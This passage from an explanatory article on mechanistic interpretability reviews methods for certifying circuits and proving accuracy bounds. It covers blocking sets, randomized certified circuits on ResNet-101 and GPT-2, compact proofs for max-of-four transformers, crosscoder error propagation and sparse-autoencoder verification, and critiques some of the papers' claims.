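The search got stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to v₁ does. If additions never broke faithful circuits, removing components one at a time would always end in a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that additions are harmless when a circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at once, the patching region includes the input region, and the network can produce together any activations that it can produce separately. The last condition is demanding. It fails, for example, when two neurons both copy x, because each can hold 1 or 5 but one cannot hold 1 while the other holds 5.

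Under the same conditions, the smallest faithful circuit can be found using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Checking only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower limit on its size. The researchers checked sets of up to three neurons in the MNIST network, and some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched the resulting limit exactly in size.

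### Certifying the search instead of the circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that the choice of components doesn't depend on a few particular examples in the discovery set. The method works with any search algorithm.

1. Delete each example from the discovery set with a fixed probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
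3. Certify a component as in the circuit if its true inclusion rate is above a threshold τ, with allowance for sampling error, and as out if its exclusion rate is.
4. Leave out the undecided components.

For images the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Replacing one image in the discovery set can affect only the runs that keep that image, which are 40% of the total. A component with an inclusion rate above 95% must therefore stay above 55%, and so keep its majority. In general, the guarantee covers

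r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

insertions, deletions or replacements, where the brackets mean rounding down. With these settings r is 1, out of 50 images per class.

Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself is guaranteed not to change, but their proof doesn't establish this. A component whose rate fell from 96% to 56% would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold, so a new run on the edited set would leave it out.

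Neither version of the guarantee ensures that a circuit agrees with the network on any input. A search that always returned the same useless circuit would be certified for any number of edits. The researchers tested the quality of the circuits separately, on 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. They kept only the circuit for a class, set the other channels to zero, and measured how often the remaining network recognised images of that class. The table shows the best score over all circuit sizes.

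| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, using 27% to 42% of the channels, compared with 40% to 70%. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse, so the strict threshold helps. The ImageNet row uses the images used to find the circuits, and the ImageNet-C row uses blurred copies of them, so only the last two rows test the circuits on new photographs.

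These scores are impressive for a classifier of one class but poor for an explanation of the network. On ImageNet-A, the circuits are right on 94% of images and the network on 7%, so they disagree on at least 87%. The test also includes only images of the class in question, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

The gains were much smaller on a vision transformer, where the best scores differed by about two points at most. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the Greater-Than task kept full accuracy with 1% of the connections instead of 4%. That certificate covers 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts. This required p = 0.99, so each run of the search used only one prompt on average.

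A big advantage of the method is its speed. Because the 1,000 runs can share most of their calculations, certifying a ResNet-101 circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit.

### Using an interpretation to prove accuracy

A third approach covers every possible input and puts the interpretation to work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

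E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the model, t an input, l the right answer, and f is 1 if the model is correct and 0 if not. The average is over all inputs, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the best possible b at the highest cost. An interpretation should make a cheaper proof possible, because someone who knows how the model works can deal with many inputs at once.

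The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLPs and 8,320 weights. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The interpretation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

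| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs only | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the way attention averages its inputs. The model must be right on the sequence 50, 20, 7, 31 if it is right on simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The third proof uses more of the interpretation. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the researchers treat them as a group and assume the worst case within that group.

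Every such proof assumes the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the part of the calculation that we understand, and three unexplained parts can each change the lead by up to 2. In the real model, the three parts may never all lower the lead at once. Unless we can show this with little computation, we have to allow for a loss of 6 and count the input as a failure.

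Understanding a little more about how a model works can make a bound much tighter. If one part of a model contributes y and another −y, with y between 0 and 63, their sum is always 0. Bounding them separately gives a minimum of −63, because it allows y to be 0 in the first part and 63 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

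Sometimes no such trick is available. The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to the simple pattern the interpretation describes. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

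These proofs don't depend on the interpretation being correct. If it is wrong, the bound is still true but weaker. Researchers can therefore use the proofs to grade interpretations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. A tighter bound is evidence that the interpretation is accurate, and a shorter proof is evidence that it is simple. Among the 151 models, those that fitted the simple attention pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. The bound has to be considered together with the computation the proof requires, because running the model on every input gives the tightest bound without any interpretation. A guarantee of 70.2% doesn't mean that the model fails on the other 29.8%.

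### Can compact proofs reach larger models?

Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand for one task. Later work on small networks that had learned group operations, a family of algebraic tasks, found that a more detailed interpretation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the manual work by deriving a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features.

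The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + e_l.

Here ε_l is an upper bound on the difference between the crosscoder's version of layer l and the real one, K_l is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and e_l is the new error the layer adds. If every layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound after six layers is 36.4, even if the real error stays tiny.

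In tests on language models that write simple stories, the bound was useful within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without it. The penalty makes the proof's simplifying assumption more accurate, but there is still no compact proof of a useful bound for a complete language model.

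### Does a proof show that the variables have the right names?

A proof of agreement can show that an interpretation predicts the right outputs or activations without showing that it labels them correctly. In the earlier toy network, where X1 and X2 are always equal, testing both allowed inputs is a complete proof, and it confirms every prediction of the interpretation that pairs its variable with the wrong one of the two.

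Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how far apart the two questions can be. They studied sparse autoencoders, whose features carry labels that people can read, and proved bounds of the form

‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for every H in a region.

H is a set of activations in the language model, SAE(H) is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and δ is the limit on the error in any single number. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder to make verification easier cut the proven bound by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features on a sentence, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. In one of their examples, replacing words with synonyms changed the leading features from ones about culturing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

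The autoencoder may not be the cause of this. Swapping a single word for a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word 21% of the time, so the features may reflect real changes in the model. The proof also may not cover every rewording. Verifiers can't yet propagate the full set of rewordings through all the earlier layers, so the researchers built each layer's region from the activations of sampled rewordings, and other rewordings can fall outside it.
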